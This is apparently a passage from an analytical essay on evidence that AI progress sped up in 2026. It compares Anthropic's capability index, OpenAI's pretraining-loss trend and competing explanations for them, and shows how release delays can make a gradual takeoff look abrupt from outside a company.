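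A doubling of overall AI progress would imply a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that capabilities come from better methods and more computation. If computation grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times, since easy ideas run out sooner when research is faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are rough.

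#### OpenAI's base models

OpenAI's record uses a very different unit, the base model, so fine-tunes, effort settings and scaffolds can't add entries. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. It proposes this loss as a measure that developers could share when setting safety standards.

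*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots 13 of these models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes an unreleased model.

The first line does not show an earlier step down in loss, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At 0.022 a year, that drop would take more than three years, so the loss must have fallen very slowly for much of the time between GPT-4 and 2026.

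This fits the objection in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then put two years of research into one base model, released around March 2026. Larger training runs followed within months. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, not because research had become seven times faster. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog of research is used up, whereas if AI is driving the change, the fast decline should continue into 2027.

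Loss is also a very incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which now supplies much of a model's skill. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but the ECI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how well models use additional output.

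| Series | Models counted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, for Mythos Preview | Anthropic's models up to Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.28 times |
| Anthropic's index, as METR used it | Anthropic's released and unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| The same index, with other developers | Leading models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 13 OpenAI base models | 7.1 times |

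All four series show faster progress, which is good evidence that something changed, but the size of the change is much less certain. The four numbers should not be averaged because they measure different things: one company's tested abilities, the industry's abilities, and one part of one company's training.

### Delayed releases and finer counts

Most people see only released models, so a change in how long companies hold models back can look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month, and the company releases each model three months after finishing it. The public record also rises by one point a month. The company then releases nothing for six months, after which it releases its newest model as soon as it is finished. The public record rises by nine points in a day, though the internal models kept improving by one point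 a month.

Nine points would have taken nine months at the old rate, and six months have passed, so the jump is only three months. Those three months come from the company's decision to stop holding models back. If the company keeps the same delay after the pause, the record rises by six points and there is no jump.

A delay before release can also hide an acceleration. METR's observations of the Mythos 5.2 snapshot date from September 23, 2026, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on November 9. At 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, progress over that period comes to almost four points, compared with two at the rate before the speed-up. If the delay stays constant, the public falls further behind as progress gets faster, and it learns of each change of speed only after the delay.

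For this reason, a gradual takeoff inside a company could seem abrupt to everyone else. The internal series might contain 20 small steps where the public series has one. The slightly weaker systems Christiano describes would have existed, but nobody outside the company could have learned from them.

Listing more versions can correct a misleading chart, but it doesn't slow progress. If a company makes four years of progress in one year, a single entry shows a jump three years ahead of the trend, while monthly entries show twelve jumps of three months each. People have the same amount of time to prepare either way. Releasing and testing models more often can help, because people can find problems in one model before the next arrives, but this depends on how much time separates the models and who gets to examine them. AlphaGo Zero passed through many intermediate versions in its first 36 hours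 of training, which left very little time to study any of them.
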